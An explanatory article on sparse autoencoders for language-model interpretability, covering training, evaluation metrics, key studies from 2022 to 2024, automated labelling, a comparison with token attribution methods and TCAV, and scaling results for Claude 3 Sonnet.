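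The calculation depends on the logarithmic loss used to train language models. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) instead used squared error to train small networks to recover 512 features from 64 dimensions. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such neuron each. Bricken and colleagues caution that the equal loss of monosemantic and polysemantic solutions seems specific to this task. Still, SAEs also use squared error, so they need not face the pressure towards polysemantic units found in the one-neuron example.

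### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use an SAE to find directions in the activations of a trained language model, without changing the model. They run the model on a large amount of text and save the activations from one layer. The SAE then processes each activation *x* in two steps.

The first step, the encoder, computes a coefficient for each latent:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + aᵢ)

Here *eᵢ* is a learned vector for latent *i*, *aᵢ* is a learned constant, and *b* is a learned vector that roughly centres the activations. The ReLU sets the coefficient to zero unless the activation matches *eᵢ* well enough. A latent is active, or fires, when its coefficient is above zero.

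The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the coefficients:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each *dᵢ* is the fixed direction of latent *i*, and together these directions form the dictionary. There are usually more latents than activation dimensions. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely turned each activation of 512 numbers into 4,096 coefficients, nearly all of them zero.

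Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The squared error falls as the reconstruction gets more accurate. The second part, the L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the coefficients, and the researcher sets its strength, λ. Without the penalty, an SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions could copy its input, using one latent for the positive values of each entry and another for the negative values. Its latents would then be no easier to interpret than neurons. A penalty on the *number* of active latents would express the goal more directly, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training. Each direction *dᵢ* must have length 1, or the SAE could lower the penalty by using longer directions and smaller coefficients.

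Researchers train the SAE without labeled data or a preset list of features. The loss also doesn't depend on what the language model does with the activation afterwards, so they can use a latent's effect on the model's output as an independent check.

A common problem is dead latents, which never fire. If a latent's ReLU outputs zero for every activation, its gradient is zero too, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling. At four points during training, they found the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps and pointed their encoder and decoder vectors towards activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. They kept the new encoder vectors short so that the revived latents would fire only weakly at first and not disrupt the rest. Of the 4,096 latents in their main SAE, 168 were dead at the end of training and another 292 fired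 on fewer than one token in a million.

Later SAEs, from 2024 onwards, use other activation rules in place of the ReLU and the L1 penalty.

### An example in two dimensions

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show what an SAE can and cannot recover. According to Elhage and colleagues, the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart:

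d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each of the three vectors has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. Suppose an SAE has learned these directions, uses the same vectors in its encoder and has no constant terms, so *b* and every *aᵢ* are zero.

If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is 2d₁. Its dot products with the three encoder vectors are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU changes these to 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns 2d₁. The SAE recovers the activation exactly, even though three features share two dimensions.

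Now suppose the second feature is also active, with strength 1, so the activation is 2d₁ + d₂:

| Latent | Dot product | Coefficient after ReLU | True strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The SAE reconstructs 1.5d₁, which underestimates the first feature and omits the second. The error is 0.5d₁ + d₂, and its squared length is 0.25 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.75. The features interfere only when both are present, so an SAE like this one works well only if they rarely occur together.

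A slower algorithm could recover the true strengths, 2 and 1, by searching for the coefficients of zero or more that reproduce this activation with the smallest sum. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic algorithms of this kind but preferred the simple encoder, partly because it handles very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the language model cannot access. An SAE's encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

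Some combinations are impossible for any algorithm to recover. The three directions add up to zero, so if all three features are active with equal strength, the activation is the same as if none were.

### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

Three numbers usually describe how well an SAE performs. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. In the example above, each of the two activations had one active latent, so L0 was 1. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

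explained variance = 1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²)

where x̄ is the average activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always returns the average.

A small error in the activation can still matter a lot to the model, so researchers also put the reconstruction into the model in place of the original activation and measure the effect on its predictions:

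loss recovered = (loss with the layer ablated − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the layer ablated − original loss)

For example, if the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 4.0 with the layer set to zero and 3.21 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 79% of the loss. Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for their SAE with 4,096 latents and 94.5% for their largest, which had 131,072.

These percentages make the SAE look better than it is, because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage that even a poor substitute compares well. Bricken and colleagues say that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer could reach similar percentages. They also expect many rare features to account for the last few percent, so a recovery of 94.5% may mean that much less than 94.5% of the model is understood.

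A stronger L1 penalty lowers L0 but worsens the reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) varied the penalty and found a smooth trade-off, with no sudden bend to mark a best setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts.

### The first three studies

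In December 2022, a few months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge started this line of work with Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Studies led by Cunningham and by Bricken followed in 2023, within weeks of each other.

| | Sharkey and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
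|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2022 | September 2023 | October 2023 |
| Language model | 6 layers, 31 million parameters | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | 1 layer, 512 MLP neurons |
| Activations | MLP | mostly residual stream | MLP |
| Activations used in training | about 15 million | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Number of latents | up to 102,400 | 0.5 to 8 times the dimensions | 512 to 131,072 |

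Sharkey and colleagues began with artificial data built from known directions. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and combined about five of them to make each data point. An SAE recovered nearly all of the directions. To measure this, they found the learned direction most similar to each true one and averaged the similarities. The result held for values of λ from about 0.03 to 0.3, and for dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. The result surprised them, because an SAE could conceivably reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions.

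The results for the language model were much less clear. SAEs of different sizes learned quite different directions, whose average similarity never exceeded about 0.4 (1 would mean identical). Dead latents had appeared in the artificial data once the dictionary was larger than the number of true features, but none appeared in the language model even with 102,400 latents. The report cautiously inferred that the model might have over 100,000 features in a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Sharkey later regretted publishing that number, because many readers took it too seriously, and strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough.

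Sharkey's later review also describes how the L1 penalty makes coefficients too small. A commenter illustrated this with an SAE that has one latent and must reproduce the number 2. With λ = 1, the loss is (2 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 1.5.

Sharkey also supervised the study by Cunningham and colleagues, which used small open models from the research group EleutherAI. The conference version lists a different first author, so the work also appears as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). The study's SAEs used the same vectors in the encoder and decoder, as in the two-dimensional example, and each took under an hour to train on a single graphics processor.

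Their main causal experiment used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". A good model continues with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues also ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the latents' coefficients. They then went back to the original sentence and changed the coefficients of selected latents to the saved values, adding the difference to the activation:

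x′ = x + Σ (new fⱼ − old fⱼ) dⱼ

If the selected latents encode the name, changing them should move the model's predictions towards those for the "Vanessa" sentence. It did, and the experimenters had to change fewer latents than principal components (the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most) to move the predictions by the same amount. SAEs trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

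Individual latents also had sensible effects on the model's output. One latent fired almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the logit of "s", which often follows an apostrophe in English.

However, the reconstructions left out a good deal. Replacing the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's output raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the average loss, so the loss rose by about 0.47. The method also worked less well on MLP layers, where so many latents died that sometimes fewer remained than there were neurons.

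### A latent for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues chose the simplest transformer that has an MLP layer, and trained their SAEs on far more data than the two earlier studies used. Because the transformer has only one layer, each latent affects the logits almost linearly, which makes its effect on the output easy to calculate.

"Towards Monosemanticity" examines a few latents in detail, including one for Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in this script, but it accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for activations above 5. The latent also misses some Arabic text. It often fails to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", where a different latent fires.

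As with a linear probe, this match does not show that the model uses the latent. To test whether it does, Bricken and colleagues ablated the latent by subtracting its contribution from the MLP activations and running the rest of the model. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, while its predictions of some punctuation shared with other scripts improved. The researchers also fixed latents' coefficients at high values while the model generated text, and the text changed as they expected from their interpretations of the latents.

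No neuron responds as specifically to Arabic script as the latent does. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 texts that most strongly activate each of the 512 neurons and found Arabic script in only one text, for one neuron. The neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have a weight of at least 0.1 in absolute value. Neel Nanda found a similar pattern when he replicated the study on another one-layer model, where 92% of the latents' directions were spread over more than ten neurons.

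Bricken and colleagues picked the Arabic latent and several others because they were easy to test. To judge more typical latents, one of the researchers rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Each could score up to 14 points, based on how well an interpretation fitted the texts that activated it and its effects on the output. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

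Bricken and colleagues then trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point, and trained an SAE on its activations. One of this SAE's latents had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic latent from the first model. Across all latents, the median correlation with the best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

These results do not settle whether a model is really made up of such features or whether they are only a convenient description of it. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic, although they think the matches between models suggest that features exist beyond any single model. Both models learned from the same text, so the matches could partly reflect patterns in that text. The ablations are better evidence that the model uses a given latent, since the SAE never saw the model's outputs during training. But they do not show that the SAE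 has found the only possible set of units, or the best one. Larger SAEs often split one latent into several narrower ones, which makes it harder to say how many features there are.

### Automated interpretation

No one can read through the activating texts of 100,000 latents. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an automated method for neurons, which researchers soon applied to latents. The version that Cunningham and colleagues used works as follows:

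1. Run the model on 50,000 short pieces of text and record the latent's coefficient on each token.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the texts on which the latent fires most strongly and have it write a description.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5, which predicts the latent's coefficient on every token of ten other texts. Five of these activate the latent strongly and five are random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients. This is the latent's score.

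The first five latents in one SAE show the range of results. The description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one about the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so it was worse than chance at predicting when the latent would fire.

On average, latents in the early layers of Pythia-70M scored far higher than individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions or principal components. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Either SAEs work less well there or the latents are harder to describe, for example because their effect on the next token matters more than the text that activates them.

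Detection scoring is a later variant. A language model receives the description and a set of whole texts, and predicts which texts make the latent fire. The score measures how often these predictions are correct. This takes less compute because the model makes one judgement per text instead of one per token, but it does not test whether the description predicts where in the text the latent fires, or how strongly.

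A high score means that the description predicts when the latent fires on the test texts, so the score depends heavily on which texts are chosen. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to Korean and weakly to HTTP requests. If the test uses only the strongest activations, "Korean text" will score well and the neuron will look monosemantic. Random texts avoid this bias, but a rare latent is inactive on nearly all of them. When Cunningham and colleagues scored latents on random texts alone, the scores fell considerably, though latents still did better than the alternatives. Bricken and colleagues sampled texts from the whole range of activation strengths, and latents again scored higher than neurons.

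A low score is harder to interpret, because the language model may have written a poor description. Bills and colleagues found that these models often missed patterns that depend on the previous or next token.

These scores also don't measure a latent's effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues tested that separately by having Anthropic's model Claude use a latent's description to judge which tokens the latent makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

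A high score also doesn't show that the language model learned the feature in training. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Its latents had a higher median score for predicted activations than those from the trained model. Many of them fired on a single token wherever it appeared, which is easy to describe and predict. When these single-token latents were excluded, the trained model's latents scored higher. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for trained and random transformers.

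## Why token scores and internal features answer different questions

Input attribution and SAEs both turn one run of a model into a list of numbers, but the lists describe different things. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan and colleagues write the scores for a prompt as

attribution(F, x, x′) = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Here F is the chosen output, such as the logit of "basketball", *x* is the prompt, *x′* is the reference input and *aᵢ* is the contribution of token *i*. A few methods, such as plain gradients, need no reference input. An SAE takes a single activation, *h*, and returns a coefficient for each latent:

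SAE(h) = (c₁, c₂, …, c_m)

There is no F in this formula, so the coefficients are the same whatever output a researcher later wants to explain.

A sparse autoencoder's latent 2,000 has the same direction in every text, so researchers can search a large collection of documents for the ones that activate it. An attribution score applies only to a token in one prompt, and the second score belongs to whichever token comes second there. "Jordan" could get the same score in a prompt about the basketball player and in one about the country, although the model presumably represents the two quite differently.

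| | Input attribution | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | a prompt, an output and usually a reference input | one activation |
| Returns | one score per token | one coefficient per latent |
| Same entries for every prompt? | no | yes |
| Depends on the chosen output? | yes | no |
| Can include a concept that is absent from the prompt? | no | yes, if the dictionary has a latent for it |
| Measures an effect on the output? | yes, in the sense that the method defines | no |

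### Two models with the same behaviour

A small example shows what token scores leave out. Suppose two models each take an input x₁, which is 1 if the first name is Michael, and an input x₂, which is 1 if the surname is Jordan. Both should output 1, meaning "basketball", only when both names are present.

- **Model A** has one internal unit, u = x₁x₂, and outputs u.
- **Model B** has two internal units, p = x₁ and q = x₁(1 − x₂), and outputs p − q.

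The unit u represents "Michael and Jordan", and q represents "Michael without Jordan". Model B subtracts q from x₁, the input for "Michael". Its output is x₁ − x₁(1 − x₂) = x₁x₂, so the two models compute the same function.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Model A: u | Model B: p | Model B: q | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
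| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both models compute the function x₁ · x₂ from earlier. At (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference input, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each input 1/2. Both methods depend only on the function a model computes, so they must give the same scores for either model.

At (1, 0), which could be Michael Phelps, the output is 0, and every method covered so far that satisfies completeness and the dummy axiom gives both inputs a score of zero. Model A has no active units on this input, while Model B has two that cancel out. If an experimenter sets q to zero, Model B outputs "basketball" for every Michael. Anyone who wants to edit the model needs to know which of the two they have, and they can't determine that from token scores.

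An SAE would reveal a difference in what the models represent, although it might not recover p and q. Model B's activations, written as (p, q), are (1, 1) for Michael alone and (1, 0) for both names. If the SAE has one latent for p and another for q, the coefficients for (1, 1) add up to 2. A single latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) needs a coefficient of only 1.41, so its L1 penalty is smaller. If the SAE's constant vector is zero, the dictionary that reconstructs Model B's activations with the smallest L1 penalty has one latent for "Michael and Jordan" and one for "Michael without Jordan". For Model A, it has only the latent for both names. Neither of Model B's latents shows that the model works by subtraction.

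The equal token scores follow from the axiom of implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues adopted it because a network with more parameters than it needs can arrive at the same function in several ways, depending on its random starting point, and they did not want attributions to vary for that reason. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which extends integrated gradients to interactions between inputs, defends the axiom for a similar reason. However, the internal structure matters to a researcher who wants to know how the model reaches its answer. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

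DeepLIFT and LRP break the axiom, but they still return only one number per input. A user who saw scores of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 1/2 and 1/2 could not infer from them that the model contains a unit for "Michael without Jordan".

### The same latents, different outputs

SAE coefficients have the opposite limitation, because they do not show which latents matter for a given output. A simple estimate of a latent's effect is

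effect of latent i on F ≈ cᵢ (dᵢ · g)

where *dᵢ* is the latent's direction and *g* is the gradient of F with respect to the activation. Suppose two latents have coefficients of 5 and 1. If the dot products with *g* are 0.1 and 2, the effects are 0.5 and 2, so the weaker latent matters more. For another output, the dot products might be 1 and 0, and the effects 5 and 0. The coefficients are 5 and 1 in both cases.

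In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested how much latents' activations and effects differ in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the residual stream halfway through the model. They defined F as the difference between two logits. They estimated each latent's effect with the formula above, then measured it by ablating the latent at one token position at a time, which is much slower.

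One prompt was 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', and F compared "sad" with "happy". Of the two latents with the largest effects, one represented a wish to be alone and was active from "alone" onwards, and the other represented sadness and was active on "John feels". Ranking latents by average activation gave a less useful list. Latents that fire on the start of any text came first, followed by the wish-to-be-alone latent, then one that responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one that responded to the word "alone".

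A second prompt needed more steps: "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The correct answer is Sacramento, and F compared it with Albany, the model's likeliest alternative among capitals that are a single token. The five latents with the largest ablation effects represented:

- Kobe Bryant
- California
- capitals
- Los Angeles
- the Los Angeles Lakers

California, Los Angeles and the Lakers do not appear in the prompt, so no method that scores its tokens can list them. Their latents are also hard to find by activation. Across the prompt, the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active, the California latent 97th and the Los Angeles latent 162nd. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the largest effects estimated from the gradient. The correlation between estimated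 and ablation effects in these case studies was 0.8, so the gradient is a good first filter but can be wrong about individual latents.

The ablations and a follow-up prompt both suggest that these latents contribute to this particular answer, rather than just firing whenever a text mentions Kobe Bryant. The follow-up prompt was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, for which the expected answer begins with "Boston". The latents for Kobe Bryant and the Lakers again had the largest effects, followed by latents for rivalries, enemies and competitors. Those for California and Los Angeles now had little effect, as one would expect if the model uses the state only when the question requires it.

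Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other comparison tokens, the method sometimes picked out latents for trivia questions or for places in general. On some other prompts, it found mainly latents tied to the output or to low-level properties of the input, perhaps because the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer. These experiments show that an SAE can expose an intermediate step, but they do not establish how often it does.

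Ablation can miss a feature that the model uses, just as occlusion can miss the importance of a repeated word. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that a model may have redundant pathways. A model with such pathways can use a feature and still give the same answer when an experimenter removes it.

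### Activations mix information from many tokens

The position where a latent fires doesn't reliably show which input tokens it depends on. For example, the sadness latent in John's prompt fires on "John feels", but the evidence for John's mood is in the earlier words about being alone.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured how widely this kind of mixing spreads. They trained LSTMs and transformers to classify texts from three datasets. For the internal vector at each position, they took the gradient of the vector's length with respect to every token's embedding and scaled the results into shares of influence that add up to 1. They then divided the entropy of these shares by its maximum, which gives 0 if a single token has all the influence and 1 if every token has the same amount.

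The average entropies ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. For transformers with ordinary attention, they were 0.76 on film reviews and 0.48 on newsgroup posts. In a text of 100 tokens, 33 equally influential tokens would give an entropy of 0.76, and nine would give 0.48. So an activation at "Jordan" is a poor proxy for the token "Jordan".

Meister and colleagues studied sparse attention, in which most weights are exactly zero. Some researchers had designed models this way hoping that the remaining weights would identify the few words behind a decision. The weights matched the importance of internal vectors better than the importance of input tokens. But making attention sparser did not narrow influence down to a few tokens, and it weakened the match between attention weights and token importance. By the same reasoning, a small set of active SAE latents at one position need not depend on only a few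 tokens.

The measurements concern the length of the whole vector, so they do not show how much of the text influences any individual latent. One direction within the vector might depend on a single word. The models were also classifiers, much smaller than current language models. Still, the measurements show that a latent's position cannot be treated as an attribution score without further evidence.

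### Labels and pooled scores

Researchers usually name a latent after reading the texts that activate it, so a sceptic could fairly say that some latents only describe the input in a roundabout way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) calculated how much of each latent's total activation came from its top 30 tokens, for the latents that ranked highest as candidates for representing reasoning. Those tokens accounted for more than half the total in 30% to 78% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A latent like this may detect little more than a small set of words, which a reader could find in the prompt without an SAE.

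Other latents do more than that, as the California latent does on a prompt that never mentions the state. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) studies a latent's role from the model's weights, without collecting texts that activate it. Comparing the latent's encoder vector with token embeddings shows which input tokens tend to activate it, and comparing its direction with the model's output vectors shows which next tokens it promotes. Two further comparisons test whether the latent changes what its position attends to and whether it makes later positions more likely to attend to that position. A latent can have a precise role in directing attention without matching any recognisable token. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise separate descriptions of what activates a latent from descriptions of what it contributes to the output.

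The criticism is therefore a reason to doubt many labels, but coefficients are still not attribution scores. Even when a latent fires on only one word, its coefficient doesn't depend on which output is being explained.

Another objection is that attributions can be combined across prompts. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that predicts what type of answer a question needs. Across a set of questions, the scores suggested general rules, such as that "total number" signals a numerical answer. They also showed that the model wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) combines attributions systematically by summarising them over a whole dataset.

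Pooling token scores across inputs cannot distinguish Model A from Model B. The two models have the same scores on every input, so any average, correlation or other summary of those scores is also the same. Pooling can still reveal a great deal about a model's behaviour, which is enough for many purposes.

### Concepts that the user chooses

Some methods share properties with both token scores and SAEs. The best known is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed for image classifiers. To find out whether stripes matter to the prediction "zebra", a user proceeds as follows:

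1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images.
2. Record the classifier's activations at one layer, and fit a linear probe that separates the two sets. Its direction, *v*, represents "striped".
3. For each zebra image, calculate the gradient *g* of the zebra logit with respect to the activation, and take the dot product g · v. A positive result means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the logit.
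4. Report the share of zebra images with a positive result.

Even a random set of images produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard the concept unless its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

TCAV needs a chosen output, as attribution does, but it works with directions in activation space, as an SAE does, so its results can refer to concepts instead of pixels. Templeton and colleagues used nearly the same dot product, g · v, for latents, but they took the direction from an SAE and multiplied the result by the latent's coefficient. TCAV ignores the size of the dot product, so a concept that always raises the output a little gets the same score as one that always raises it a lot.

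Kim and colleagues compared TCAV with saliency maps in a controlled test. They wrote captions, such as the word "cab", on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on data with different proportions of wrong captions, then tested each network without captions to see how much it had relied on the picture. TCAV's scores closely followed this measure of reliance for the cab and cucumber classes. Fifty people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

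One of the two saliency methods in that test was integrated gradients, which satisfies all the axioms discussed earlier. People had to infer how important a concept was from a map of pixels, and the maps did not support that inference. The pixel scores themselves may still have been correct. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the similar point that users often want to know whether "glass" or "paper" mattered, and pixel scores do not relate to such concepts.

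TCAV requires someone to think of a concept first and find examples of it. SAEs learn their dictionary without labels, and *Position* (2025) argues that this suits them to discovering concepts that nobody has specified in advance.

### Where researchers draw the line

Sundararajan and colleagues studied a network's behaviour on a specific input, and distinguished this from research on what individual neurons compute. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a survey, draws the contrast more sharply, comparing the move towards studying a model's internals to psychology's move from behaviourism to cognitive neuroscience. It says attribution methods "still neglect the model's internal architecture". This criticism is slightly unfair, since gradients pass through every layer on their way back to the input, but the result does contain only input scores.

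SAEs and attribution are more reliably distinguished by what they describe, internal states or tokens, than by how many inputs they cover. An SAE can describe one activation from one prompt, and attributions pooled across inputs can expose a spurious pattern like the one for "charles". The two methods therefore do not quite fit a related distinction used by Meister and colleagues, between understanding a model, for example by identifying spurious patterns it has learned, and understanding a single decision.

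Zhang and colleagues argue that scoring input tokens, training examples and internal components are three versions of one problem, and that studying them separately has wasted effort. The techniques do carry over. An experimenter can delete a token, retrain without a training example or ablate a neuron, and Shapley values can divide an output among tokens, examples or neurons. If Zhang and colleagues are right, researchers in each area could borrow solutions to shared problems, such as heavy computation and scores that vary between runs.

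In Model B, Shapley values give different results for the inputs and the internal units, even though the formula is the same. At (1, 0), both inputs score 0, while the internal units p and q score 1 and −1, so only the internal scores show that anything happened inside the model.

Zhang and colleagues describe the three types of attribution as complementary, citing the example of a model whose token scores show no reliance on sensitive information while some of its neurons encode biased patterns. They leave SAEs out of their strict definition of component attribution because an SAE learns new components instead of scoring existing ones, though a later attribution step can score the components it learns. They disagree with those who would keep these methods separate mostly about how to organise research, and they have a good case on that point.

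### Which users need which answer

If a model misreports a contract, the person checking it needs to know which clause led to the error. Token or sentence scores are the right tool for this, and a list of active latents such as "legal language" would be little help. Token or sentence scores also suit a developer looking for words that trigger wrong answers, or a security team looking for a planted instruction. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that most attribution scores are not causal effects unless further assumptions hold, and that users rarely state or check those assumptions.

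A researcher who suspects that a model has inferred something the text never states, such as a user's mood, has to look at the model's internal states. If the researcher can name the property and collect examples, a linear probe is enough to detect it, and TCAV can test its influence on an output. SAEs are more attractive when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. Even then, the active latents only describe the internal state. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that showing a latent plays a part in the model's computation requires interventions with suitable controls.

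Explaining why a model gave one answer instead of another may require both token scores and internal features. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) uses integrated gradients to score each token's effect on a latent's activation instead of on the model's answer. In one text, two latents for sport were active, but the name of the news agency AFP also strongly activated a latent for world events. Token scores for the final answer would not have separated the sport and world events influences, and the latents alone would not have shown that "AFP" activated the world events latent. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) likewise starts from the latents that matter for an output and traces their importance back to the input tokens.

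## Larger dictionaries and new training rules, from 2024

Early studies of SAEs used only small models, so in 2023 it was unclear whether SAEs would work on the kind of model people use every day. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported results from three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The SAEs found interpretable latents at this scale, but most of the largest dictionary went unused and the coefficients were still too small. Several groups tried to fix these two faults with new training rules.

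### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The Kobe Bryant example comes from the smallest of the three SAEs. All three use the ReLU and the L1 penalty, and reconstruct activations from the same middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. A latent counted as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

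| Latents | Dead | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that ever fired.

The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger dictionary must be trained for fewer steps. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations of the two and recorded the lowest loss for each amount of compute. The loss fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of compute cut it by about the same percentage. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also followed power laws, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster. The researchers used these scaling laws to choose how long to train their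 largest SAE.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is only a proxy for interpretability, which they had no direct way to measure. They also checked which concepts had their own latent, using between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency passed a threshold slightly below one over the number of working latents. For the largest SAE, this threshold was roughly one word in 12 million. If that pattern continues, a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

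Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. The reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Still, the researchers think they may be orders of magnitude short of a full set. They expect that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training Claude did.

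### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known latent in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every case, this latent had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. It also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text, so it does more than detect certain words.

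Another latent responds to errors in code. It fires on a variable misspelt as "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function.

Templeton and colleagues named these latents after the texts that activate them most. To check the names, they had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, from 0 for an irrelevant text to 3 for a clean match. The names fitted the strongest activations very well and the weaker ones less well. For example, the bridge latent fires weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions.

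*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of critical notes, argues that such names give a false sense of security. By its visual estimate from the published graph, "Golden Gate Bridge" describes less than 10% of the latent's activations, and the median activation has nothing to do with the bridge. This would matter if a developer used the code error latent as an alarm, because a low threshold would set it off on plenty of correct code and a high one would miss some errors.

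A commenter replied that small activations affect the model's output less than large ones, so weighting each activation by its strength would be fairer. Templeton and colleagues likewise do not consider very weak activations especially meaningful, and they found that rounding them down to zero could make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. This is a reasonable defence of the latent's name, but an alarm that responds to any activation would still be unreliable, because a user who sees only that the latent is active cannot conclude that the text is about the bridge.

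The notes also dispute Templeton and colleagues' evidence that the SAE had not simply rediscovered neurons. For 82% of the latents sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. The notes call 0.3 remarkably high, because correlations in a simulation with random data stayed below 0.02. Both can be true if the latents are related to individual neurons, but not closely enough for a neuron to replace them. Claude 3 Opus was also better at predicting the activations of 100 random latents than those of 100 random neurons.

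### Steering and safety-related latents

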